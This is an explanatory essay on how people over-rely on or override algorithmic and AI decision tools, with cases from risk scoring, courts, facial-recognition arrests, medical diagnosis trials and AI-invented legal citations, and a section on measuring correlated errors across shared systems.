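In January 2025 the Spanish government announced a new version, VioGén 2, which could no longer label a woman as facing no risk. Police would have to enter more information about each victim, agencies would share more of it, and some women would get personal protection plans. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), signed on 15 January, established the new police protocol. Officials described the changes as a long-planned update.

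The change didn't happen all at once. When the BBC reported on the death of a woman named Lina in February 2025, it said the lowest risk level was due to disappear soon. Lina had gone to the police in January, and VioGén had rated her at medium risk, which meant a follow-up within 30 days. She died about three weeks later, in a fire her former partner allegedly started.

Comparisons of agreement rates from before and after the overhaul need to account for the removal of the "not appreciated" level. An officer who used to raise a woman from that level to low was overriding the system. If the new version starts her at low, he no longer has to override it, so overrides can fall even if every woman ends up at the same level as before.

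### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Pennsylvania gave researchers something close to a seeded-error test on live cases. In August 2016 Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, gave its child-welfare hotline workers a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20. The score reflects the predicted risk that the authorities will remove a child from home or that someone will report the family again. Workers decide which calls to investigate. If the score for removal risk was 18 or more, the tool labelled an investigation "mandatory", although a worker could still decline with a supervisor's approval.

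The software wrongly read parts of some families' history as zero, so the score on the screen differed from the one the tool should have calculated. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the two scores for calls up to December 2017. Workers investigated 66% of all cases with a mandatory label, but 57% of those given the label by mistake.

Workers were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. When an investigator visited, more than half of the cases with scores that were too low led to further services, compared with 15% of the others. Workers did much less to correct scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale.

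Workers rejected about a third of the tool's firmest recommendations. The 66% figure alone can make this look like a failing, but the comparison of scores suggests that many of those refusals were sensible. It also shows that more than half of the mistaken labels still led to an investigation. Nobody knows how many of those families the workers would have investigated anyway, because the county had no record of their first judgments.

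In this study, a score was "wrong" if it differed from what the tool would have calculated with the right data, though the corrected score could also be wrong about the child. The workers had heard the call, could open the family records that the software had misread, and had learned the job before the tool arrived, advantages that other reviewers may lack. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well, a question that can't be answered from these records.

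A later study of the Allegheny tool, by Cheng and colleagues (2022), compared investigation rates for Black and white children. Workers' decisions narrowed the gap from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%, according to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026).

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, have since measured children's outcomes in a randomised trial of a similar tool. The trial followed 4,681 children in a large Colorado county and randomised whether teams of social workers could see a family's score. Teams recorded the score in 73% of the cases where they could see it. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower in the group whose scores teams could see.

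The teams achieved this without carrying out more investigations overall or investigating high-scoring children more often. They sent investigators to more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those in better health. The tool summarised a family's history but didn't use the new allegation. Notes from the meetings suggest that the summary let teams concentrate on what had changed. An auditor who checked only how often the teams investigated high-scoring children would have missed the benefit.

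The result needs to be replicated elsewhere. A combined measure of harm, based on six kinds of hospital visit, improved by 0.05 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.046, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Also, groups of about five people made these decisions in the county, and they might have questioned a score more readily than a single worker would.

### Judges and risk scores

Research on American courts has found more resistance to risk tools than blind obedience. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses nine facts about a defendant, including age and criminal history, to help judges decide on release before trial. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe its first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases. The court followed the PSA's recommendation in 70% of the cases where it was available. Having the PSA did not significantly change how often the court released people who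 reoffended or restricted people who would not have reoffended.

A judge will often reach the recommended decision unaided, so the 70% agreement rate doesn't measure the tool's influence. Researchers can calculate the recommendations for cases where the judge didn't see them and count how often the decisions matched. If 68% matched there, for example, displaying the recommendation would have raised agreement by only two percentage points.

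Following the PSA more often might not have helped either. Ben-Michael and colleagues reanalysed the trial in 2025 and found that the PSA's recommendations alone would have produced more false positives than the unaided decisions. They concluded that the tool was unnecessarily harsh in recommending cash bail.

The trial's null result may not apply to other courts because, as Grimon and Mills point out, the trial evaluated only one judge. That judge also saw some cases with the PSA and some without, and could have carried lessons from one kind to the other, which would make the tool's effect look smaller. The researchers tested for this and found no evidence of it, but Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, note that the test may have had too little statistical power.

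Kentucky's 2011 bail law, described earlier, also made risk assessment compulsory. In a 2018 study of more than a million cases, the legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that judges at first changed how they set bail but gradually returned to their old habits, and that releases rose only slightly.

Kentucky judges overrode low and moderate ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones, according to a 2019 study by Alex Albright that De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise. Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more closely. Both patterns widened the racial gap after the reform, and a statewide override rate would not have shown either pattern.

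Judges in Virginia also used risk scores less as time went on. In a 2024 study, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac examined scores meant to help divert low-risk offenders from prison. Higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but judges often showed leniency to young defendants whom the tool rated as high-risk. The researchers estimated that consistently following the tool's recommendations would have reduced imprisonment but slightly increased reoffending. Whether the judges were mistaken to depart from them therefore depends partly on how someone weighs a young person's prison sentence against a possible crime.

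Some judges are better than others at overriding an algorithm's recommendations. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2025 study by Angelova and colleagues in which a minority of the 62 judges made better decisions than the algorithm recommended. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although having such an address was a weak predictor of misconduct. A court could use such comparisons to learn which reasons for an override to accept.

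Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance by judges. That is a reasonable summary of average behaviour in the few American courts with good studies, but an average can't rule out over-reliance by some judges or in some kinds of case. Few experiments last long enough to show habits forming. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, mostly in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes with continued use.

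One proposed measure is the "habituation effect", the difference between the results of people who have had the tool all along and those of people seeing it for the first time. Suppose a score improves decisions by four percentage points for judges who have just received it, but by only one point for judges who have had it for a year. The habituation effect is then minus three points, and a trial that ended after a week would have missed it.

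### Two scores for the same applicant

Decisions can closely match a score that had little influence on them. Lee and colleagues tested this at a selective American university in its 2021–22 admissions cycle. They built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission about equally well but were trained on slightly different past data. Each model scored every applicant from 1 to 10, and admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random.

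The models disagreed about 14,305 of the 19,545 applicants, or 73.2%. Applicants with higher displayed scores were much more likely to get in, which could look like deference in ordinary records. But when the models disagreed, showing officers the higher score instead of the lower one raised the probability of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Officers' decisions probably matched the scores mostly because both reflected the same strengths in the applications.

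The experiment is less reassuring than it first appears. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, so an effect at the top of that range would improve an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter. When the two scores differed, they were also only about two points apart on average, so officers rarely had to choose between a very good score and a very bad one.

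Lee and colleagues can't tell whether officers ignored the scores or used them while allowing for small differences. The university had presented the score as a rough signal to help officers decide where to focus, and no score admitted or rejected anyone automatically. The result is therefore weak evidence about a benefit office where a high score stops a claimant's payments. The method could still be useful there if the office has two equally good models and is willing to use either.

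### Arrests after facial recognition

Police use facial recognition to compare an image of an unknown suspect with a database of photographs. The software returns the faces that look most similar, whether or not the suspect is in the database. Police policies usually treat a match as a lead that an investigator has to confirm with other evidence. In several known wrongful arrests, detectives didn't properly confirm the match.

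Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. A search using a still from the shop's security video had returned his old driving licence photograph. The report on the search warned that it was not a positive identification or sufficient grounds for an arrest. Before the arrest, detectives put his photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had only seen the theft on video. She picked him. Police held him for about 30 hours, and the case was later dropped.

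The contractor's choice added very little, though it looked like independent confirmation. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, and she then confirmed the resemblance using the same video. Even a real eyewitness can pick the wrong person this way, because the search has already found someone who looks like the culprit. Evidence that doesn't depend on his face, such as phone records, fingerprints or a receipt from somewhere else, would be a much better check.

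Police missed or disregarded similar evidence in other cases. Nijeer Parks spent ten days in jail in New Jersey in 2019 over a theft and an escape by car in a town about 30 miles from where he was at the time. In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although nobody had described the woman involved as pregnant. The victim had picked out an old photograph of Woodruff after a facial recognition search.

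These cases fit weak automation bias, in which people don't look at the contrary evidence. But a detective may also skip checks because he has too many cases or trusts the witness. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need to know what the detective believed before the search, when he received the match, and which checks he made between the match and the arrest. In 2024 Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit and agreed that its police would not arrest anyone because of a facial recognition match, or a line-up that followed directly from one, without independent evidence.

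In January 2025 The Washington Post counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after facial recognition matches. The count can't show how often this happens, because nobody has a reliable national total of arrests made after such matches. Eight would be 0.8% of 1,000 arrests, but only 0.008% of 100,000. The count is probably too low as well, because police reports don't always mention facial recognition, and an innocent person who pleads guilty to get out of jail may never learn that a search led to the arrest.

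A police force could estimate its own rate by taking every search from a given period, including those that produced nothing useful, and tracing each one to its final outcome. Someone outside the investigation would then have to check a random sample of the arrests, including those that ended in guilty pleas.

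## Checking reliance on AI in medicine and legal work

Medicine has far more experiments on reliance than policing or the courts, because researchers can show doctors wrong advice about a past or fictional patient without hurting anyone. Hospitals need separate results for how much a tool helps overall and how much harm it does when it is wrong, because a single average can't show both.

Suppose doctors working alone diagnose 75% of 1,000 patients correctly. A new tool diagnoses 900 of these patients correctly and the other 100 incorrectly, and the doctors find both groups equally difficult to diagnose.

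| Correct diagnoses | Tool right (900 patients) | Tool wrong (100 patients) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 675 | 75 | 750 |
| Doctors with the tool | 810 | 40 | 850 |

The tool raises doctors' accuracy from 75% to 85%, but among the 100 patients it gets wrong, correct diagnoses fall from 75 to 40. Overall accuracy doesn't show those 35 extra mistakes, but a hospital that looked only at them might reject a tool that adds 135 correct diagnoses among the other 900 patients. Doctors' accuracy rises 15 percentage points when the tool is right and falls 35 when it is wrong, so the overall benefit would disappear if the tool were wrong for 30% of patients. Experiments on wrong advice often use error rates at least that high, so their averages don't predict what would happen in a hospital.

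### Wrong suggestions about scans

The best-known medical experiment is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

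*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of scans correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures for very experienced radiologists were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Those gaps overstate the harm from wrong advice because they also include the benefit of right advice. Diagnostic Imaging reported that the researchers had no comparison with radiologists reading without AI. For example, if inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the scans correctly on their own, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40, which together make up the 60-point gap.

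Two smaller studies did include unaided readings. In one that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. For the cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that eye-tracking showed the readers looking at these cancers less often and for less time. These were omission errors, since the screen did not label the breast as healthy. The researchers deliberately filled the test with AI mistakes, so readers may behave differently when misses are rare.

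The other study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested how false alarms affect readers. Nine readers looked at brain scans, some of which an AI system had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. On those scans, inexperienced readers gave the lowest rating of suspicion in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. Thirty readings per group probably means only three readers in each, so this is weak evidence that experience protects people. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study were clearly affected by automation bias.

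### Language models with planted errors

Researchers have since run similar experiments with language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical resources. Half the doctors saw error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients.

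Doctors with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed recommendations for three of the six patients. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 20. That is an average across all six patients. If the errors affected scores only for the three patients with flawed recommendations, doctors scored about 28 points lower on those three. Use of the chatbot was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

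The trial shows that a course doesn't make doctors immune to wrong advice. It can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. It also had no group working without AI, so some of the 14 points may reflect help that the second group didn't receive rather than harm from the errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that also measured their decisions without AI. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but incorrect advice made them much less accurate than they were alone.

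Warnings may reduce the harm from faulty AI recommendations. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, 72 doctors trained in AI diagnosed six patients with access to recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the doctors were also shown ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. For each recommendation, they saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the judgments of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

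The trial tested the two warnings together, so it doesn't show which of them worked. The errors may also have been unusually easy for other models to spot because the researchers had planted them. If a language model makes a mistake that the three checking models share, the traffic light could turn green and make the doctor more confident in a wrong answer.

### When a citation makes wrong advice convincing

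Many medical AI systems now give sources with their answers, which ought to make checking easier. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied one such system, CORA. It finds passages in dermatology guidelines and a textbook, and a language model answers from them. Forty-six doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited passage supported it, and decided whether to change their own.

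With CORA, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong, or almost five corrections for every new error. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, by contrast, the pathologists made more new errors than corrections. No group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about each question twice.

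The doctors often resisted bad advice. When they were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer in 31 of 48 decisions. But it mattered a great deal whether they thought that CORA's sources supported its answer:

| Situation | A source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
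| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

A cited passage can discuss the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct. Chanda and colleagues argue that such a citation may be more dangerous than none, because it makes the answer look verified. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't randomly vary citation quality. A doctor who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously, in which case her change of mind would explain her rating rather than the other way round. The most worrying figure is also based on only 23 decisions.

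CORA was wrong in only 17 of the 23 cases where doctors changed a right answer to a wrong one. In the other six, the doctors seem to have abandoned a correct answer that CORA had also given. An auditor who counted every change from right to wrong as automation bias would have attributed those six to CORA as well.

### Explanations and coincidental agreement

Evidence on AI explanations is mixed. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't solve the problem. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues found a more encouraging result for written explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 difficult cases with no AI or with one of three kinds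 of output from GPT-4, by then an old model.

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning from an AI were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. A plain answer was associated with a gain of 5.0 points and a ranked list of five diagnoses with a gain of 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. The list also seemed the most misleading format. When its first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists repeated it between 63% and 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for step-by-step reasoning.

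Spitzer and colleagues suggest that reading the model's reasoning helps doctors find its mistakes. Their figures give only limited support for this, since radiologists who saw a plain answer matched the model's wrong diagnoses about as rarely as those who saw its reasoning, between 25% and 31% of the time. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave a plain answer (75%). Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for the model's correctness, but the advantage was no longer significant when they included only cases where all three answer formats were right or all three were wrong.

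A misleading case can lead a doctor and a machine to the same wrong diagnosis, even when the doctor hasn't followed the machine. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to all of them, but the doctors saw its suggestions in about half, chosen at random.

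When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. Most of the apparent deference was therefore coincidence, and the remaining 17 points weren't statistically significant. Doctors included the correct diagnosis in their top three in 74.6% of consultations when they could see the suggestions and 62.3% when they couldn't. One author works for the company that makes the assistant. Doctors in the comparison condition couldn't use reference books or websites, which probably made the assistant look more useful than it would be in ordinary practice.

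### Does access to a language model help?

Trials that simply give doctors access to a language model have had different results, partly because they use different comparisons. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, let 50 American doctors use their ordinary resources, with or without GPT-4. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have rejected good advice or asked poor questions, but the trial didn't test either explanation.

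*AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it first or used it as a second opinion. Neither arrangement was clearly better than the AI alone. People with less knowledge may gain more from AI. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Those with a language model named the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case, a rare blood vessel disease, 85.3% of the students with the model were correct and none of the others were.

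These students would probably have done worse if they had distrusted the model. The trial doesn't show whether they could have recognised a wrong answer, and they would have had the least chance of doing so in cases like the one nobody solved unaided.

There are fewer results from working clinics. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, published a study of 39,849 patient visits. Clinicians worked as usual while a language model read their notes and interrupted if it detected a possible mistake. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool than among those without it. The two groups' patients didn't differ significantly in whether they reported having recovered. OpenAI supplied the model and had an interest in the outcome, but the study is better evidence about ordinary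 practice than an exam on fictional patients.

*AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, describes 102,059 online consultations in which the clinician's diagnosis appeared on the AI's list 84.2% of the time. The clinicians could see the list, so the figure doesn't show how often they or the AI were right.

### A large trial in breast screening

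The strongest medical evidence comes from the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary breast screening or screening with AI. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. Lund University says the software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

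Sánchez reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, while the number of readings fell by 44%. With about 53,000 women in the AI group, that means roughly 74 more cancers were found. The rate of false alarms was almost the same.

Finding more cancers at screening doesn't rule out over-reliance, because a radiologist might still overlook a tumour in a scan with a low AI score. Some of those tumours would appear before the next screening, as interval cancers. The researchers counted 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, which is the source of AusDoc's 12%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the headline overstates the evidence. Screening with AI did pass the researchers' test for being no worse, even with far fewer human readings.

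MASAI compared two complete ways of running a screening programme, so it doesn't show how often a low score led a radiologist to ignore something. To find out, a hospital could give a sample of low-score scans to a second radiologist who can't see the score. The trial also didn't measure overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that would never have caused harm, or deaths from breast cancer. Some of the 74 extra cancers could be overdiagnosed.

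### Do doctors lose skill?

A tool can improve doctors' work while they use it and make them worse when they work without it. Wang and Baiocchi call the second effect the "skilling effect", the difference in performance between people who have used a tool and then lose it and people who never had it. Suppose doctors find 30% of a certain kind of growth if they have never used AI, 40% while using it, and 26% on a day when the software is down. The tool adds ten percentage points when it works, and the skilling effect is minus four percentage points.

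The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy. Doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and software can mark possible ones on the screen. Sánchez describes a trial of 685 patients in which this software raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. In another trial of 1,058 patients, the share rose from 20.3% to 29.1%.

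Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared how often 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas without AI, before and after the centres introduced it in late 2021. In the three months before, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, they found them in 145 of 648 patients examined without AI (22.4%), a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients.

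In the later period, the date of a patient's appointment determined whether the doctor used AI, so doctors weren't keeping the software for difficult cases. But the before-and-after comparison wasn't randomised, and differences in the patients or the season may have affected the results. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived. Doctors might have missed more adenomas just because they were tired or hurried.

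The results with AI strengthen this objection. After the software was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is lower than their earlier unaided rate. Loss of skill alone wouldn't easily explain that, given how much the software helped in the randomised trials, so something else about the patients or the work had probably changed too. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for some differences and still found that AI exposure was associated with lower detection, but they couldn't adjust for everything.

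Even if AI caused the whole drop, "loss of skill" may be the wrong description. Doctors who expect the software to catch what they miss may look less carefully when it is off, and they could recover within days if someone pointed this out. Three months also seems a short time for people who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose an ability. A good test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software, withdraw it at different times, and compare everyone's unaided detection in the same weeks. Wang and Baiocchi propose a design of this type. Until somebody runs such a test, the Polish study gives hospitals a reason to measure unaided performance regularly, but it doesn't establish that AI makes that performance worse.

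### Invented cases in court filings

The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study had to judge whether a real passage supported an answer. Lawyers who use language models often have a simpler task, which is to check whether a cited case exists. Searching a legal database takes minutes and will usually reveal a made-up case, so lack of time is a poor excuse for these errors.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline in New York, a lawyer used ChatGPT to find precedents for a brief filed in March 2023. Six of the cases were invented. Court rules already required anyone who signed a brief to make reasonable enquiries into the law behind it. But according to Judge Kevin Castel's decision on sanctions, the lawyer who signed the brief read none of the cases and relied on the colleague who had written it. That colleague had searched for one of the cases, failed to find it, and assumed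 that it was unpublished or hard to obtain.

His reasoning is a good example of strong automation bias, since he noticed the contrary evidence and explained it away. Automation bias may explain the original brief, but it doesn't explain the worse conduct that followed, when the two lawyers misled the judge. After the airline's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find several of the cases, the court ordered copies, and the two lawyers submitted text that ChatGPT had produced. Castel fined them and their firm US$5,000 and found that they had acted in bad faith, partly because they had stood by the cases after others questioned them.

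An English case shows how a check can be missed when each person assumes that someone else has made it. In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, decided in June 2025 together with a similar case, 18 of the 45 authorities cited in the claimant's documents didn't exist. The claimant had done the research himself, using AI tools among other sources, and his solicitor submitted it to the court without checking it. The High Court found it extraordinary that a lawyer had relied on his client for legal research. It also said that existing professional guidance on AI wasn't enough by itself.

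### Court orders that skipped review

Judges' offices have made similar mistakes. In July 2025 two American federal judges withdrew orders containing serious errors. Julien Neals's opinion in a securities case in New Jersey included quotations that didn't appear in the decisions it cited. Henry Wingate's order temporarily blocking a Mississippi law on diversity programmes named people who weren't parties to the case and quoted allegations that nobody had made. In both cases, lawyers for one side noticed the errors.

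Senator Charles Grassley asked the judges for an explanation, and their letters became public in October 2025. Neals wrote that a law student intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission and against his office's policy. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used the AI system Perplexity to help with drafting. Both said the orders had gone out before the usual review, which in Wingate's office included several readings and citation-checking software.

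These letters are the judges' own accounts, and no outside investigator tested them. If they are accurate, the reviewers never did the review, so they didn't defer to a machine. Telling them to be more sceptical of AI would have made no difference, but requiring a named person to confirm each citation before anyone could publish an order might have helped. Neals replaced his spoken policy on AI with a written one, while Wingate began requiring a second independent review and printed copies of every case cited in a draft. Wingate's change addresses the failure more directly, since a written ban still depends on the intern obeying it.

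### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte, a consulting firm, about A$440,000 to review the computer system that helps penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department published Deloitte's report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to publications that didn't exist, including a book attributed to one of his colleagues. The report also contained an invented quotation from a judge in the Federal Court case that had ended Robodebt's averaging.

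The department published a corrected version in October. It removed the quotation and 14 of the original 141 references, and disclosed for the first time that Deloitte had used GPT-4o for part of the work. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations hadn't changed.

Deloitte accepted that some references were wrong but didn't publicly confirm that AI had produced them. It also didn't say publicly who was supposed to check the references or whether anyone had tried. The errors got past both the firm's review before delivery and the department's review before publication. The published record doesn't show whether the reviewers trusted the AI, trusted a colleague or never opened the reference list. To find out, an investigator would need the drafts, their edit histories and the names of those who approved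 each version.

### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains a public database of court decisions from around the world that deal with AI-invented material in filings. In early November 2025 it contained 509 cases and he was adding several a day, so the total must now be much higher. The cases involve both lawyers and people representing themselves.

The number shows that the problem is common enough to matter, but like the count of wrongful arrests after facial recognition, it isn't an error rate, because the total is unknown. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers write with AI, since most courts don't require them to disclose it. The count also leaves out invented cases that no opponent or judge looked up, and those that a judge noticed but didn't mention in a decision.

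For the same reason, the database's rapid growth doesn't show that lawyers are becoming more careless. More of them are using AI, and judges and opponents now know to look for invented cases. A court could measure the error rate directly by looking up every citation in a random sample of filings. The sample should include some filings from before ChatGPT's release in 2022, because lawyers also misquoted cases before they had language models.

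## Judging whether shared systems make errors coincide

When several offices rely on the same system, one mistake can count against a person at all of them. Each office's error rate is the same whether or not the others make the same mistakes, so testing one office at a time can't show whether their errors coincide.

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers use the same algorithm, or algorithms built on the same components. This doesn't always make their errors coincide, because offices can use the same score differently. Scores from rival suppliers can also fail on the same people. An investigator therefore has to measure the errors as well as count the suppliers.

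### Counting the people whom everyone rejects

Outcome homogenisation means that the same people receive the same result from different decision-makers more often than their separate rates would predict. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure it with a ratio:

share of people who fail everywhere / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

Here f₁ is the share who fail with the first decision-maker, f₂ the share who fail with the second, and so on. The denominator is the joint failure rate that independent decisions would produce. If three employers each reject 20% of the same applicants and their decisions are independent, all three would be expected to reject 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of applicants. If the employers all apply one rule to the same information, they will all reject the same 20%, and the ratio is 25.

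The ratio can be small even when the harm is large. If each of three employers rejected 80% of applicants, independence would predict a joint rejection rate of 51.2%. If all three used the same rule, the ratio would be only 1.6, although four applicants in five would be rejected by every employer. An investigator should therefore report the joint rejection rate alongside the ratio.

A high ratio also doesn't prove that anyone shares a system or has made a mistake. If 20% of the applicants for a lorry-driving job have no licence and every employer rejects exactly those people, the ratio is again 25. Counting only wrongful rejections avoids this problem, but employers rarely find out whether someone they rejected would have done the job well.

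### How much a second or third system adds

When several systems produce numerical estimates, such as forecasts or predicted costs, their error correlation shows how much an office gains by averaging them. Error correlation is the degree to which two systems go wrong on the same cases and in the same direction. If n estimates have equally large errors and every pair has a correlation of r, their average is as precise as the average of this many independent estimates:

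n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Three sources with a correlation of 0.77 count as 3/2.54, or about 1.2 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, they count as 3/1.4, or about 2.1. Adding more sources cannot raise the effective number above 1/r, where r is the correlation. An office that consulted a hundred systems with a correlation of 0.77 would have the equivalent of about 1.3 independent estimates.

Correlation doesn't detect an error that every system makes on every case. If three systems all overestimate every claimant's income by £100 and otherwise err independently, the correlation between their errors is zero, but the average of their estimates is still £100 too high. An investigator should therefore check the average error too.

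### How a more accurate ranking can lead to worse hires

Sharing an algorithm can also hurt the organisations that use it. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that two firms can each have good reason to adopt a more accurate hiring algorithm and both end up with worse staff, even when the algorithm is working normally.

In a simplified version of their model, two firms each want to hire one of three candidates. Asha is worth 10 to either firm, Ben is worth 2 and Carl is worth nothing. A correct ranking puts them in that order, while a mistaken one puts Ben first, Carl second and Asha last. Each firm can use its own panel of interviewers, which gets the ranking right 60% of the time, or buy an algorithm that gets it right 80% of the time. The two panels err independently, but if both firms buy the algorithm, they get the same ranking. The firms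 hire in random order, and each takes the highest candidate on its list who is still available.

If both firms use the algorithm, they overlook Asha whenever it is wrong, which is 20% of the time. Two panels overlook her only when both are wrong, which is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. Ben gets a job in every case, so the firms do better with two panels than with one superior algorithm. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires:

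| What the firm uses | Competitor uses a panel | Competitor uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own panel | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| The algorithm | 6.4 | 5.0 |

A firm gains by choosing the algorithm, whatever its competitor does. But each firm gets 5.0 when both choose it, compared with 5.2 when neither does. A firm that carefully tested the algorithm against its own panel would find that the algorithm did better, and the firm's own records would not show the loss.

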